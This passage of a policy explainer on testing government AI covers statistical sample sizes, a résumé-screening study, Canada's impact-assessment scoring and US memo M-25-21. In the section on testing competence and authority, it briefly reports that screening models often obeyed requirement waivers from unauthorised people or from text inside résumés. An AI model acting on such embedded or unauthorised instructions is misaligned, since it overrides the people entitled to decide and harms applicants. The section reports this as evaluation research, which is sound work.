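A system that fails almost half the time could therefore still pass five demonstrations in a row, and the agency needs 299 cases without a failure to support a claim of "under 1%". The number of cases soon becomes impractical as the claimed rate falls. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. A developer interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) described a more typical effort, in which three people tried about 100 queries and settled on the system's instructions if the results looked good. Even if all 100 answers had been right, the true failure rate could have been as high as 3%.

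The agency needs more cases if any fail. To support "under 1%" with 95% confidence, it needs 473 cases with one failure and 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, gives figures for a looser standard, a limit of 5% at 90% confidence: 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

The agency should choose the number of cases beforehand. If it stops whenever the results look good and adds cases whenever they don't, it will approve too many bad systems. Some statistical methods, such as the one in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, let testers look at the results at any time, but they produce wider bounds and so need more cases.

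Measuring ordinary accuracy also takes large samples. If the agency wants 95% confidence that a system is more than 85% accurate, and an 80% chance of approving one whose true accuracy is 90%, it needs roughly 300 cases. To tell a 90% accurate product from an 85% accurate one, it needs roughly 700 cases for each, or fewer if both products answer the same questions.

Published comparisons sometimes fall far short of this. In a Canadian parliamentary committee hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, a member quoted the Auditor General's finding that the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, had answered two of six questions accurately. Public AI tools had answered five. A score of two out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%, and five out of six with one from 36% to almost 100%. Charlie may well have been less accurate, but six questions are too few to establish that.

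These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but often they aren't. Lonkar warns against treating several invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, because software that misreads one will probably misread the others. Questions written from the same web page have the same problem. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* generated nine question-and-answer pairs per page, so 300 of its questions might come from as few as 34 pages. If the system gets either all or none of each page's questions right, then even with no errors on those 300, its failure rate could be as high as 8%, rather than 1%.

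The reference answers can also be wrong. Three people checked a sample of 100 CitizenQuery pairs. Even if they had found no errors, up to 3% of the full set, or about 650 reference answers, could still have been wrong.

Setting separate limits for several severe errors also increases the number of test cases needed. Five separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence that all five are right. The simplest correction is to use 99% confidence for each, which raises the number of clean cases needed for each kind of error from 299 to 459. The agency will probably be able to do this only for the few errors that worry it most.

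Kaur points out that the bound also holds only for questions like those in the test. If all 299 questions came from claimants who write fluent English, the 1% bound applies only to questions from such claimants.

### Repeated runs and long tasks

Because a model's answers vary, the agency should run each case several times. An average of 90% could come from an assistant that always gets the same one question in ten wrong, or from one that gets each question wrong one time in ten. In the first case, the agency can find the topics the assistant gets wrong and send them to staff. That won't work in the second case, because an error could come up on any question.

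Repeating cases measures consistency, but it doesn't replace testing more cases. Suppose the agency runs 60 cases five times each and sees no failures. If the answers never vary between repeats, the agency can only claim a failure rate under about 5%, not under 1%, because the 300 runs provide no more evidence than 60 would.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose an assistant helps someone complete a ten-step application and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and all must be right, only about 60% of applications will be right (0.95¹⁰). Getting 95% of applications right would require about 99.5% accuracy on each step. Real steps are rarely independent, since a later check may catch an earlier mistake, or one misunderstanding may make every later step wrong. The agency should therefore test complete applications as well as single steps.

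### A worked example from résumé screening

Roy and colleagues built a test of this kind for hiring. They started from 14 job descriptions based on recruitment material in India, in fields from software to medicine, and had a language model write a résumé for each with exactly the required qualifications. They then made 14 altered versions of each résumé, seven with one, two or three required qualifications removed and seven with one, two or three preferred ones added. This gave them 210 résumés, and they knew in advance whether each altered version should do better or worse than its original. Experts in the fields compared some of the pairs, and 79.6% of their 186 judgments agreed with the intended order, so the answer key was open to dispute.

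The researchers gave the résumés to four models, 20 times each, and asked for a decision in six ways: shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. Removing one required qualification from a résumé should lower a model's average judgment of it, and the table shows for how many of the 14 jobs it did.

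| Model | Shortlist or reject | Rating, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Scores did better than pass/fail verdicts mainly because a verdict changes only when a résumé crosses the model's own cutoff. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0, compared with 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and 81.2 when three extra ones were added. It shortlisted all three versions every time, so the verdicts alone would not have shown an employer any difference between them.

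The comparison somewhat favors scores over verdicts. Even a drop of a fraction of a point counts as a success, and a score that moved at random would fall about half the time, whereas an unchanged verdict counts as a failure. A lower score also doesn't guarantee the right decision. MiniMax-M3 lowered its score for the software résumé but still shortlisted the applicant, who lacked three things the job required.

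To use scores, an employer has to choose a cutoff, but the same score means different things from different models. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's own shortlisting ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer who switched models and kept a cutoff of 60 could unintentionally change who gets an interview. To choose a correct cutoff, the employer needs résumés on which qualified people have already made decisions, because a cutoff that matches a model's own shortlisting can still be wrong.

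Comparing résumés directly caused a different problem. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest did best in last place. The résumés themselves were identical each time, so position alone changed the result, though the experiment doesn't show why. An employer can run each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie. Testing every order soon becomes impractical for longer lists, since four résumés have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

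The researchers also changed only the applicants' names. They found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames associated with protected castes and other surnames. For names associated with US racial and ethnic groups, three models again showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An employer would have to repeat this check for the model it plans to use.

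### Testing competence and authority separately

A screener could judge qualifications perfectly and still waive a requirement at the request of someone without the authority to waive it. Roy and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests, in which requests came from people with different permissions or from text inside the résumés. With no rules about permission, the models often complied when they should not have. Explicit rules and a clear separation between instructions and applicants' documents reduced this substantially, though the size of the reduction varied by model.

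A test of authority needs cases where the system should comply as well as cases where it should refuse. A screener that refused every exception would pass all the refusal cases but be useless to a manager entitled to make exceptions. The researchers also checked the reasons the models gave. If a manager waives a requirement, the record should show the waiver and not list the requirement as met.

The benefits agency could likewise write cases in which a claimant asks the assistant to confirm that a late form will be accepted, and check that the assistant passes the request to someone who can decide. The organization also has to enforce permissions in the surrounding software, because instructions make a model less likely to grant requests it shouldn't, but don't guarantee that it won't.

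### Turning failures into new cases

No team thinks of every case in advance. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners, who described a constant cycle of finding unexpected failures and editing the system's instructions. Their test cases were often just examples in a shared document, and one practitioner said that full human review was possible only about once a month.

Lee and Kahng built a tool that makes each failure a permanent part of the test. The user marks an answer as wrong and writes down why. The tool then produces three similar cases to show whether the reason applies more widely, and the user labels them. After the user revises the instructions, the tool reruns every case collected so far as a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.

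Suppose the claimant assistant tells a Californian with $10,000 in savings that they can't get food benefits. The team records that the assistant made this mistake because it applied the federal limit. The team then adds the same question for Texas, for a household with a disabled member, and for someone who doesn't mention a state. If the team corrected the mistake by telling the assistant to ignore savings, the assistant would fail the Texas case.

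Lee and Kahng tried the tool with 16 people, who wrote instructions for moderating online comments. Participants collected an average of 14.2 test cases with the tool, compared with 7.9 using a simpler version. About 52% of the cases exposed a failure, compared with 27% for the simpler version. The resulting systems also agreed better with the participants' own judgments on 20 real posts, with an F1 score of 0.69 instead of 0.56. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were unacceptable with the share of unacceptable posts that the system flagged.

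This was a small study of university students who had ten minutes for each task. The simpler version also lacked the tool's automatic examples and suggested edits, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from growing the test set. A simulation gives better evidence that writing down reasons and trying similar cases helps. One round of revision raised accuracy from 40% to 50% with these two steps, but only to 43% without them. Over repeated rounds, accuracy levelled off at about 59%.

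A test set that grows as the team adds failures is useful for improving a system, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the system fails. At first it overstates the failure rate, because the team chose many of the cases after seeing the system fail them. Later it understates the rate, because the team has adjusted the instructions until those cases pass. The agency therefore needs a second set, newly drawn from real questions, that the people improving the system have not seen. Once they have used that set to make changes, the agency must add it to the first set and draw another.

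### Recording what the test left out

Finally, the agency should record what it tested: the version of the model, the instructions, the documents, and the number of cases for each task and group of users. It should also list what it did not test. For the claimant assistant, that might include questions in Spanish, the unwritten practices of county offices, and conversations that last several days. Roy and colleagues list similar gaps in their own work, which used artificial résumés and did not examine how recruiters use the results or whether the chosen applicants do well in the job.

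The agency can limit the model's use in areas where it has not tested the model. For example, if it tested no questions in Spanish, it can refer Spanish speakers to its staff until it has tested some.

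## What do algorithmic impact assessments find out?

Besides testing a system, an organization has to decide what the system is for, who is responsible for it and what people can do about a bad decision. Some governments use algorithmic impact assessments to settle these matters before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an assessment and publish the results before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment records how serious the decisions are and which safeguards officials plan, but its score doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong.

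### How the score works

The assessment is an online questionnaire in which each answer carries points. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The form the Secretariat used in 2024 had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

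| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project: purpose, clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System: what it does, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: whether staff can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Decision: what kind of decision it supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: effects on rights, health, finances and so on | 20 | 52 |
| Data: sources, sensitivity, personal information | 16 | 55 |
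| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards for data quality, fair procedure and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the project also earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80%), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels: Level 1 (up to 25%, little or no impact), Level 2 (26% to 50%, moderate), Level 3 (51% to 75%, high) or Level 4 (76% or more, very high).

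Suppose a department wants a language model to recommend whether to approve benefit claims. The project has 61 mitigation points and a raw score of 90. The team then agrees to publish its procedure for checking data for bias, a promise that was worth one point in an earlier version of the form.

| | Before the promise | After the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation points | 61 | 62 |
| Deduction | None | 15% |
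| Final score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of the maximum | 53% | 45% |
| Impact level | 3 | 2 |

The project has dropped a level, although nobody has run the model on any claims. The score would be the same whether the model was wrong about one claim in 50 or one in five. The deduction changes a project's level only near a boundary, since a project drops from Level 3 to Level 2 only if its raw score is between about 85 and 99. Some of the safeguards that earn points, such as letting staff override the system, probably do reduce harm, but a safeguard earns points once it is planned, before anyone knows whether it works.

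Unknown answers can also lower the level. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about, but it also means that an unknown risk adds as little as possible to the score. In the earlier form, questions about using several data sources, taking data from connected devices and linking to other computer systems were worth four points each. If the benefits team could not answer those three, its raw score would fall from 90 to 78, which is Level 2 without any deduction.

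Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, when they should know the answers. But the first result guides which safeguards they build, so an impact level that is too low at that stage may still lead to inadequate safeguards.

### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a revision proposed in November 2024, lists the duties for each impact level. Every level requires a plain-language notice to the public, and the other main duties increase with the level.

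| Duty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General account of the system | Also reasons for each refusal | Also reasons for each refusal | Also reasons for each refusal |
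| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the worked example, promising to publish one procedure would therefore remove the requirement that a person make the final decision on each claim and let a less senior official approve the system.

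The current tool page lists testing and monitoring among the duties that apply at every level, and accuracy testing doesn't increase with the level. The older directive required departments to set up processes to test for unintended bias but didn't mention the accuracy of outputs. The 2024 proposal added accuracy. It would also require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides. Before launch, they would have to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair and effective. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, consultation on the proposal ran until January 8, 2025, with publication planned for late spring.

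The proposal would require departments to develop "processes" for testing, but it sets no minimum number of cases and no acceptance threshold. A department could test 30 cases, find no errors and cite that as its process, even though the result is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The wording would be the same for Level 1 and Level 4 systems.

Peer review could make up for some of this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests allowing one to three months for it. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and must declare conflicts of interest. They first check the questionnaire answers against the evidence. If a discrepancy calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. They then examine data quality, fairness,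 privacy, security and readiness for use. The department publishes the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

Departments should give reviewers documents that include performance measures, and reviewers should have access to the model "where possible". But the guide describes their work as checking answers and documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". A good reviewer could call a missing error rate a major problem, which might well be enough to delay the launch. The reviewer can't supply the error rate, though, unless the department also arranges for someone to run the system on cases with known answers.

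### Two assistants for federal pay staff

Canada's federal government has a large backlog of pay problems from its Phoenix payroll system. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) announces the launch of the Compensation Virtual Assistant, a search tool for the advisors who work on pay cases. The tool checks an advisor's question against approved policies and drafts a summary with links to the original documents. Without it, an advisor may have to search collective agreements, directives and bulletins on pay rates by hand.

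The description is clear about the job and the expected benefits, which include faster, more accurate and more consistent work, but it gives no error rate, number of test cases or comparison with advisors working without the tool. For this job, a department would want to know how often the assistant picks the wrong collective agreement, uses an old pay rate or leaves out an exception. The links should help advisors catch a summary that misstates its source, but they won't help much when the assistant has missed the relevant document.

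The same department also published a full questionnaire, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, for an earlier assistant meant for the same staff. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* dates the questionnaire's first release to April 2024. The assistant worked on cases more than a year old, starting with "acting" cases, in which an employee temporarily fills a more senior position. It compared account data with pay rules and recommended what to do. Its raw score was 54, and 31 of those points came from questions about data. It also earned 38 mitigation points, which under the form then in use were enough to cut the score to 46 and place it at Level 2. That level would have allowed the system to decide alone, but the department left every decision to the advisors.

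The only measured result in the questionnaire is that the assistant reduced handling time on acting cases by an average of 22%. The department didn't report how many cases this covered, how it made the comparison or how often the recommendations were wrong. Without an error rate, the time saving is hard to interpret. If correcting a wrong payment takes five times as long as handling a case without the assistant, added errors in 4.4% of cases would cancel the whole saving. The assistant may instead have reduced errors, in which case the saving would be larger than 22%.

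Some of the other answers are odd. The department expected "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, though the assistant helps to decide what they are paid. It cited possible cost savings and faster resolution of cases but did not mention underpayment or overpayment. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because staff would have less tedious work, so the form counted a benefit as risk. The department also earned a mitigation point for stating that information would stay in a closed system with no connection to any other system, although it had already stated that the system would connect to other IT systems.

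These answers were worth only a few points each, so correcting them might not have changed the level. They matter more as evidence of how the department thought about the job. The assistant could hurt someone mainly by contributing to a wrong payment, and the section on economic interests was the obvious place to discuss that.

In the questionnaire, the department also committed to logging every recommendation, the version of the system that produced it and each time an advisor overrode it. The log would show how often advisors rejected the assistant's advice, but not how often the advice was wrong, since advisors can accept bad advice or reject good advice. To estimate the error rate, a department could have experts check a random sample of the logged recommendations.

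Departments can choose to describe checks on outputs in these documents. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a machine-learning system that helps recalculate unemployment benefits, mentions random manual spot checks. For the pay program, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* reports 160,000 cases as one public target for AI and automation. A case would add to that count whether or not it was handled correctly.

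### Which language models the directive covers

The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it gives an official a summary, score or recommendation while they are making such a decision, even if the official has the final say. Pilots are also covered once their outputs contribute to decisions about real people.

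| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officials | A chatbot that directs the public to government websites |
| A summary of a client's information, used to decide eligibility | A summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| Software that screens résumés for interviews | Help with brainstorming or drafting documents |
| Recommending that an official approve or refuse a benefit | Experiments that affect no real clients |

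It is harder to tell whether the directive covers an assistant that answers the public's questions about benefits. The assistant does more than direct people to websites, but its answers aren't decisions by the department, so the directive may well not apply. Yet a wrong answer could keep someone from applying for benefits, and then there would be no decision for the directive to cover or for the person to appeal.

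The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, so the agency's chatbot, Charlie, doesn't need an assessment under it. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat encourages departments to comply as far as they can.

A department that replaces the language model in a covered system probably has to repeat the assessment, because the guide treats an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities as a significant change. Security patches don't count as significant, nor does retraining that leaves the system working much as before. It can be hard to tell whether an update to a language model is significant, because a supplier can describe it as minor when it has changed the answers to some of the department's questions. The department would have to rerun its own tests to find out whether the answers had changed.

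Even for AI outside the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends measuring performance throughout the AI's life. It leaves each department to choose the measures and the standard.

### How well departments complete the questionnaire

Most of the evidence on quality comes from the government. Benoit Deshaies, an official at the Secretariat, told the World Privacy Forum for its report *AI Governance on the Ground* that the assessments had improved in the five years since the process began but that their quality still varied. Departments don't have to work with Deshaies's team, but Deshaies suggested that those that do produce more robust assessments. This is plausible, though more careful departments may also be more likely to ask for help.

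People outside the Secretariat had similar concerns. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that participants wanted better assessments that were easier to find, a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight and a check on whether the existing requirements worked. The last request is probably the most important. To find out whether the questionnaire prevents harm, someone would have to compare the assessments with what happened after launch, not just collect opinions about how well departments fill in the form. For example, they could check whether systems with higher scores caused more serious complaints.

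Publishing the form at least lets outsiders check the department's answers. Anyone can compare the claim that the pay assistant is a closed system with its links to other systems, or notice that the only measured result is about speed.

### Europe's version

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment, on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using certain high-risk systems, they must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. A private employer that screens applicants with AI would generally not have to do this, even though the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk.

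The European assessment has no points or levels, so a department can't move a system into a lower category by adding safeguards. It also doesn't test performance. The Act covers accuracy separately, mainly through duties on the system's provider, which must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. That figure could come from cases quite unlike the buyer's.

The duty has not started yet. EU lawmakers had set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems, but in June they approved a delay. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) and McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), both law firm briefings, give December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The fundamental rights assessment applies to systems in that group, so it should start then too.

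### The case for the questionnaire

Departments first complete Canada's assessment at the start of design, when they may have nothing to test. It wasn't designed as a performance test, so it would be unfair to judge it only as one. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* similarly comes before purchase or development, and it records commitments about testing that a later plan must implement. US federal agencies also have separate duties to assess impact and to test.

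It also makes sense to assess impact first because an agency can't sensibly set an acceptance threshold until it knows how a mistake could harm the person affected. To complete the questionnaire, officials must consider whether they could reverse a decision and how long its effects would last. They must also name the senior official responsible, explain why they want automation and consider doing without it. A team could run accuracy tests without doing any of this.

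The pay assistant's assessment supports this argument only in part. In the questionnaire, the department gave a clear purpose, named one of its branches and stated firmly that advisors would make the decisions. But it answered no when asked whether clients would have a planned or established process for challenging a decision. The project still had enough mitigation points for the deduction, even though that answer earned none. The assessment recorded the gap but did not require the department to close it, though employees may have had other ways to complain about their pay.

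The deduction is also hard to reconcile with the argument for assessing impact first. If the score is supposed to show how much a mistake would matter, an audit trail shouldn't lower it. A wrongly refused claimant loses the same amount of money whether or not the department kept a log. A simpler design would leave the impact level unchanged and record the safeguards separately, so officials could see both.

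The argument from timing is weaker for the second questionnaire, which departments complete just before launch. By then they have a working system, and the Secretariat already wants them to confirm that their answers match what they built. They could also report how many cases they tested, how many severe errors they found, how staff did on the same cases and what threshold they had set beforehand. For the pay assistant, this might have meant testing it on several hundred acting cases that experts had already resolved and counting how often its recommendation would have produced the wrong pay.

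## When must a US federal agency test a system before using it?

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, requires a US federal agency to test an AI system before using it if the agency decides that the planned use is "high-impact". The agency must also take six other precautions. For other uses, M-25-21 at most encourages testing. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies manage themselves. They are narrower than Canada's directive, which covers any system that helps an official make an administrative decision, because US agencies consider how much the decision rests on the system's output.

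### How an agency assigns the label

AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or otherwise significantly affects people's rights or safety. M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening applicants for federal jobs, deciding who gets benefits and detecting fraud against government services. An official can conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, but must explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the conclusion at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons.

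A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. But under M-25-21, AI can also assist with a listed activity without being a principal basis for the agency's decision. Most disputes about the high-impact label have been about the phrase "principal basis".

M-25-21, like Canada's directive, might not cover the assistant for benefit claimants. Its list includes deciding claims, but the assistant only answers questions, so a federal agency could argue that no decision is based on the assistant's output.

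An agency decides whether a tool is high-impact before it has to run any test, and if it decides that the tool isn't, it may never run one. This order is a weakness because the label depends partly on whether staff rely on the tool's output, which is partly a question of fact. Suppose officials follow 98% of a tool's recommendations on whether to approve loans. The recommendations may nearly always be right, or the officials may have stopped checking them. A test on loans with known outcomes would help to show which.

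### What the label requires

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, effects and costs; get an independent review; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep testing and reviewing the system, to catch harm and changes in the system or its use |
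| Training | Teach operators to interpret and act on this system's output |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say |

Agencies that buy a language model usually can't inspect it. Under M-25-21, they must still test it, either by sending it queries and observing the answers or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. The first method is safer, since a supplier that has the test questions could tune its product to them.

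Like Canada's proposed rules, M-25-21 sets no minimum number of test cases and no acceptance threshold. The impact assessment is more demanding in one respect, because the agency must compare the system's expected benefits with its existing process. To do this properly, an agency would have to find out how often its own staff are wrong. The independent reviewer can be anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system.

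Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them and, when possible, people can choose whether to take part. Agencies must still apply the practices "where practicable". Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, says this exemption was not in the Biden administration's version of the rules. The exemption makes some sense, because a pilot is itself a way of testing. But M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, and members of the public may be the first to encounter the system's errors.

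The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies have rarely granted waivers, perhaps because deciding that a use isn't high-impact exempts it from all seven practices at once.

If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it safely. Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to make their uses comply.

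### How agencies have used the label

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the federal technology news site FedScoop, reports about 3,600 uses for 2025, 12% of them high-impact. Agencies had presumed another 110 to be high-impact but determined that they weren't. Agencies compile the inventories themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

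The share of AI uses labeled "high impact" varies widely between agencies. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the label covered 59% of uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, but only two of nearly 450 at Health and Human Services (HHS). Differences in the agencies' work explain some of this variation, but a health department would normally have many uses that affect health.

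One HHS office receives hundreds of forms a day about the safety of children released from its care. In 2024, HHS listed an AI tool that would extract information from these forms and recommend which ones staff should handle first. HHS labeled it safety-impacting, the earlier equivalent of high-impact. A very similar entry in 2025 includes extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but not setting priorities, and HHS determined that it wasn't high-impact. If the tool no longer ranks the forms, the lighter label is easier to defend. But if it failed to extract a report of violence, staff might take longer to respond to the report.

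FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS's January 2026 inventory had 51 high-impact uses and 46 that officials had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. One of the 46 is a tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format and that these are not a principal basis for any decision, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home.

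In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, extended this reasoning to job applicants. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports OPM's advice that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, even though screening applicants is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM argues that when an official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision.

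This argument works only if the official reviews every applicant. If a tool scores 500 applicants and an official reads only the 20 highest-scoring files, the official may judge those 20 independently, but the score is the only basis for rejecting the other 480. By OPM's reasoning, the tool should then count as high-impact. Reading all 500 files would avoid this, but the tool would then save little time. An agency that overlooked this problem could let a model assess applicants without the kind of test that Roy and colleagues ran on résumés.

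An agency's inspector general sometimes disagrees with the agency about whether a system is high-impact. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a pilot at the Small Business Administration (SBA) that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency accepted the recommendation to develop one.

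### Why not test everything?

M-25-21 tells agencies to match their precautions to the risk and to remove unnecessary requirements. This makes sense because many uses are routine, such as searching documents or helping programmers write code. If agencies had to write an impact assessment for each, their few experts would have less time to assess facial recognition and medical tools. Small agencies may have no such experts. Langevin gives the example of the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which does sensitive work with limited resources and was still developing its procedures.

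Delaying a tool can also do harm. HHS had a backlog of forms about children's safety because it was short of staff. A tool that made the forms easier to search might well protect children even if it made some mistakes. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained of "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, criticized OPM's view of applicant evaluation but thought the guidance was generally a step forward because it gave agencies clear instructions.

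These arguments justify a light process for low-risk uses, but they don't show that assessing applicants is low-risk. OPM itself reminded agencies that the high-impact label doesn't prohibit a use. M-25-21 also offers few options between imposing seven duties and imposing none. An agency could require a few hundred test cases for any AI that informs decisions about people, and reserve all seven duties for the most serious uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. A rule covering any AI that is part of the process would apply to many more uses, so it would probably be practical only with lighter duties.

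### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded to the deadline. The reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their statements with the inventories.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had met every requirement; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired or moved back four others |
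| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed the independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for its other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all requirements |
| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
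| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, HHS, DHS, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory |

The deadline led several agencies to withdraw uses or add information about safeguards. But a completed field shows only that the agency reported a test, not that the system did well on it. Some of the relabeling was probably right, since a records system may have little effect on anyone's rights. Still, an agency that changes a label just before a deadline needs to give a good reason.

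DHS updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguards. But it had also removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already published for that tool. The department moved a license-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" status, which may exempt the reader from the seven practices. It also added the high-impact label to a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration.

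DHS also retired a résumé screener built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had labeled the screener high-impact. FedScoop found that the inventory still listed its pre-deployment testing as in progress after ICE had started using it in January.

A DHS directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21 should still apply. Critics expect officials to find justifications anyway.

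### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for military veterans, applies the high-impact label more readily than most agencies and reported meeting the April deadline. Even so, its chat tools were not held to the requirements. The fullest account of this is VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published in June by the department's Office of Inspector General.

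VA was piloting Ambient AI Scribe to draft clinical notes. It labeled the scribe high-impact and adopted all seven practices, including testing before use. VA also gave staff two general chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and allowed them to enter patient information into both. A clinician could paste a visit transcript into either tool, add a prompt and get a draft note. VA labeled neither tool high-impact, so neither had to go through the same checks.

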